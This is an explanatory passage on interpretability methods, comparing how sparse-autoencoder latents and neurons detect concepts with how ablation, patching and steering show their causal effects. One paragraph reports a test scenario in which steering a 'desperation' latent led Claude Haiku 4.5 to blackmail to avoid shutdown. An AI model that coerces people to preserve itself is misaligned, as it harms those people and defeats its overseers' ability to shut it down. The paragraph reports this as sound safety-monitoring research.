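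In language models too, a latent that detects a concept may not make the model produce it. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, scored 100 autoencoder latents from every layer of two Gemma 2 models. For each latent, they listed the 20 tokens that its direction promotes most. The input score is the share of the latent's most strongly activating tokens that are on this list. The output score measures how much raising the latent on a neutral prompt increases the probability of a listed token. Latents in the first half of the network tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero, while those in the last third showed the reverse. One latent that fired on "primary" had an input score of 0.82, but strongly raising it only made the model repeat "school". Another had an input score of 0 and steered the model towards coherent text about hair. That latent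 could still be a good detector, for example of words that tend to come before "hair", because the input score only counts activating tokens that are on the list.

Dropping latents with low output scores raised the steering score on a standard benchmark from 0.29 to 0.55 at one layer and from 0.39 to 0.47 at another. The paper reports a two- to threefold improvement, but it measures this against lower scores from an earlier study, so dropping those latents accounts for only part of the gain. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) also found that picking the latents with the highest statistical scores was not the best way to steer.

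### Removing, replacing and raising a unit

A causal test changes a unit's activation while the network processes an input, then compares the output with the original. There are several ways to change it:

- Zero ablation sets the activation to 0.
- Mean ablation sets it to its average over many inputs.
- Resampling copies its value from another input. Researchers usually call this patching when they choose that input for a particular difference, such as the presence of the concept.
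- Steering, which Härle and colleagues used, strengthens or weakens the unit's contribution.

The researcher should measure outputs related to the concept separately from unrelated outputs, because overall accuracy can hide a large effect on a few classes. In early work on image networks, *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (Morcos, Barrett and colleagues, 2018) found that a unit's selectivity for a class poorly predicted how much removing it reduced overall performance. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) removed a unit for beds from a network that recognised 365 kinds of place. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6 to 50.4 per cent, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and 15 for bedrooms.

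*Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) reports a clean test in a network that solves Sudoku puzzles. It used 1,000 positions in which two cells each had only one possible digit. Mean-ablating the neurons for one cell lowered the logit of that cell's digit by 11.4 and raised the logit of the other cell's digit by 0.66. General damage to the network would have lowered both logits.

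The result can depend on the replacement value. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) avoids setting activations to zero because zero can lie outside a neuron's natural range and cause damage unrelated to its function. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, gave the language model Qwen3-0.6B ten questions about capital cities, each with two options. Zeroing 12 selected neurons cut the model's margin in favour of the right answer by 27 per cent, while zeroing 12 random neurons barely changed it. But replacing the selected neurons' values with those from other capital questions changed the margin by about 1 per cent at most. Their activations were almost the same on every question, so zeroing them removed a constant that the model relied on. The test provided no evidence that they held information about a particular city.

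Zeroing neurons can also fail to reveal their effect on the output. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, took the 50 neurons in one layer of multilingual BERT whose average activations differed most between masculine and feminine Spanish words. Zeroing these neurons caused errors in 1 per cent of predictions, while shifting their activations towards the averages for the other gender caused errors in 49 per cent. After the shift, the model gave the right word in the wrong gender in 37 per cent of predictions, and the errors in the other 12 per cent were side effects.

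Steering results also depend on strength. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026) examines a latent in Qwen3-1.7B that fires on disclaimers about being an AI. Without steering, 87.5 per cent of the model's answers to questions about its identity included such a disclaimer. Raising the latent strongly reduced this to zero. Someone who tested only that strength might conclude that the latent suppresses disclaimers.

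### Why a null result does not prove irrelevance

Suppose two identical units are 1 on toxic texts and 0 on all others. The network calculates a logit of 10 × (unit 1 + unit 2) − 5 and converts it to a probability. On a toxic text, removing units has these effects:

| Units left | Logit | Probability of "toxic" |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 15 | 0.9999997 |
| Either one | 5 | 0.993 |
| Neither | −5 | 0.007 |

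Removing one copy lowers the probability by less than 0.01, and then removing the second makes the network fail to detect the toxicity. The logit falls by 10 each time, so measuring the logit would show the first copy's effect. But if the network used the larger of the two activations instead of their sum, removing one copy would not change the logit.

*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026) reports this kind of redundancy in Llama 3.1 8B. After "an", six neurons in six layers promote words that start with a vowel. The researchers switched off all the other MLP neurons in those layers except four that are important on a large share of inputs, and then tested every subset of the six. They measured the change in next-word probabilities by KL divergence, which is 0 if nothing changes.

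| Neurons kept, out of six | Average KL divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| All but the two that work best as a pair | 0.65 |
| Only the strongest | 0.68 |
| None | 4.56 |

The strongest neuron recovers most of the behaviour on its own, yet removing it from the full group changes almost nothing. But in a group that copies names from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

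Removing a feature's direction from the whole layer avoids the problem, because it affects every unit that carries the feature. In *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026), changing a single unit that distinguished function words from content words had a negligible effect, but removing the corresponding direction from the layer's output did 148 times as much damage as removing a random direction.

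Latents can be redundant too. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen could suppress any one of three latents without affecting the model's recipes or instructions for changing a tyre. When they suppressed all three, placeholders replaced some of the text in 7 of 72 completions, compared with 6 of 2,400 when they distorted the activations by the same amount in random directions.

### Similar latents with different effects

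Two latents can also look alike but have different effects because later layers use them differently. *Downstream Connections Predict Which Features Will Steer Model Behavior* (Goel, Kauvar and Turner, 2026), a preliminary note from Anthropic, describes two latents that both fire on "green" and directly promote words for green. They come from a cross-layer transcoder, which is related to the sparse autoencoder but approximates the computations of a model's MLPs. When the researchers asked the model for the colour of grass, inhibiting one latent changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", while inhibiting the other had no effect.

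The researchers then looked at which later latents each of the two influences, using the weights between them and how often they are active together. The effective latent was connected to general colour naming, including a latent that makes the model say "green". The other was connected to numerical colour codes. Inhibiting it changed the answer to "What is the hex value of green?" from the code for green to the code for blue, so it had a function that the earlier test on a single prompt did not reveal.

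To test whether these connections help in general, they collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking latents. Only one latent in each group changed the answer to a given prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the candidates, and the score was (rank of the right latent − 1) / (number of candidates − 1). Always ranking the right latent first would give 0, and random guessing would average 0.5.

| Information about each latent | Average score |
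|---|---|
| Strongly activating examples | 0.457 |
| Examples and directly promoted words | 0.446 |
| Examples and downstream connections | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

In a group of five, 0.355 corresponds to an average rank of about 2.4, compared with 3 for guessing. Ten groups are also too few for a precise estimate. The connections can help researchers decide which latents to test first, but they can't replace the test.

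The choice can matter for safety monitoring. In a scenario where an AI assistant could use blackmail to avoid being shut down, the researchers increased the activation of several "desperation" latents in Claude Haiku 4.5. Only one led the model to blackmail. Its connections suggested that it concerned acting on desperation, whereas the others seemed to concern talking about it.

Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, offer a more general explanation. For a small step along a direction, the change in the probability of concept-related words is approximately

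capacity × responsiveness × alignment.

Capacity is how strongly the step changes the output overall. Responsiveness is √(*P*(1 − *P*)), where *P* is the current total probability of the concept-related words. It is 0.5 when *P* is one half but only 0.01 when *P* is 0.0001, so a step has little effect if the context makes those words very unlikely. Alignment is the correlation between the change in each word's logit and whether the word belongs to the concept. If alignment is negative, the step suppresses the concept.

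Across four models and 50 concepts, low capacity reduced the effect by 84 per cent and low responsiveness by 95 per cent. Shafran and Geva also trained linear probes using only directions that the later layers were sensitive to. This improved steering by 17 to 118 per cent, depending on the model, and reduced detection accuracy by only 3 per cent. Many directions can therefore detect a concept about equally well, and ordinary probe training does not favour the ones that affect the output.

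### Removing objects from generated images

Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2026), in *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models*, tested whether latents that detect an object can also remove it from generated images. They used four autoencoders, including a version of Härle and colleagues' guided autoencoder, whose latents had steered language models well. For each object, they selected the latents most active when it was present and pushed them in the negative direction. In an alternative method, they used the latents only to locate the object, then overwrote the activations there with activations from elsewhere in the same image.

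| Autoencoder | Object no longer recognised: steering | Object no longer recognised: overwriting | Images with artifacts: steering | Images with artifacts: overwriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAeUron | 87.2% | 85.4% | 57.0% | 16.3% |
| SAEmnesia | 94.7% | 91.4% | 49.8% | 15.5% |
| Guided (G-SAE) | 78.1% | 94.0% | 43.1% | 22.5% |
| SDXL Turbo autoencoder | 13.9% | 14.4% | 61.0% | 8.0% |

An automated judge found artifacts in only 1 to 2 per cent of images generated without any intervention. The judge probably understated the damage from steering. On a subset of 150 images, 18 people found artifacts in 91 per cent of those steered with SAEmnesia, while the judge found them in 40 per cent. The recognition figures can also make steering look more effective than it is, since a classifier may fail to recognise an object simply because the image is ruined.

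At typical steering strengths, between 19 and 84 per cent of activation values fell outside their original distribution, so the later layers received inputs unlike any from normal operation. The steering results therefore do not show that the latents are irrelevant to the objects. Successful overwriting confirms that the latents locate most objects well, but it does not show that they cause the objects to appear, because it replaces everything stored at those positions.

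The latents that best detect a concept sometimes also affect the model's output. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) edited red lights, stop signs and pedestrians into road scenes. The latents that responded most to these edits also tended to increase braking when raised directly.

### Causal strength and selectivity

Training can change the causal importance of a group of neurons without making the individual neurons more selective. Ranka, Pandere and D'souza (2026), in *Topographic Training Concentrates Causal Circuits Without Improving Neuron Monosemanticity*, placed the units of an image network on a grid and added

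α Σ ‖*w*ᵢ − *w*ⱼ‖², summed over neighbouring units *i* and *j*,

to the training loss, which encourages neighbours to have similar weights. For each of 20 image classes, they took the 16 neurons with the highest activations and copied those activations into the network while it processed an image of another class. They divided the resulting change in the logit by the change from 16 random neurons. Their monosemanticity score is 1 for a neuron that responds to a single class and 0 for one that responds equally to all.

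| α | Effect relative to random neurons | Monosemanticity | Average distance on the grid | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.68 | 0.234 | 10.60 | 61.2% |
| 0.1 | 2.27 | 0.235 | 10.53 | 61.4% |
| 1 | 2.79 | 0.236 | 9.95 | 59.6% |

The relative effect rose by two thirds, while monosemanticity hardly changed. The evidence that the circuits became spatially concentrated is weaker. The researchers chose the neurons by activation, and at the highest α these neurons were only 6 per cent closer together than without the extra term. The increase in the relative effect is highly significant if all 60 combinations of class and training run are treated as independent, but not significant if the three runs are treated as the sample (*p* = 0.082). The monosemanticity score is also based only on image classes, so a neuron that responded solely to fur would score low.

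Bocini's (2025) master's thesis, *Beyond Anecdotal Evidence*, combines selectivity and causal effect in one measure, InterpScore. It averages four scores between 0 and 1: selectivity, causal impact, robustness to altered images, and how reliably people recognise the concept in the neuron's images. For causal impact, Bocini measured how much the network's final description of the image changed when a neuron's activation was set to zero and when it was doubled.

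| Score, for ten neurons in CLIP | Range |
|---|---|
| Selectivity | 0.999 to 1.000 |
| Causal impact | 0.084 to 0.310 |
| InterpScore | 0.361 to 0.616 |

Selectivity had little room to vary, because Bocini chose these neurons for being highly selective. The results still show that equally selective neurons can differ more than threefold in causal impact. But most of the variation in InterpScore comes from human recognition and robustness, which had standard deviations of about 0.26 and 0.14, compared with 0.07 for causal impact. The causal score also counts movement in any direction, so a neuron for mushrooms could score well by changing what the network represents about the background.

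### What a causal test can settle

An intervention can show that a unit affects a particular output, which a correlation with labels cannot, but it does not show that no other unit could do the same. In a second experiment, Yavuz asked three language models two-step questions, such as the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. Patching in the activations of 12 neurons from the first step ("Which country?") made the models prefer the intermediate answer (France, in this example) in 28 of 32 cases. In 17 of those 28, two subsets with no neuron in common were each enough to produce this preference. Patching in activations from an unrelated question also removed most of the preference for the right answer, so part of the effect was general disruption. The same neurons had much weaker effects on other questions.

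Ablation also does not show how the network uses a concept, as *Causal Abstraction* (2023) points out. It also cannot establish which concept a unit represents. If a network uses a unit that detects anger to flag toxic texts, removing that unit will reduce the number of flags, just as removing a true toxicity unit would.
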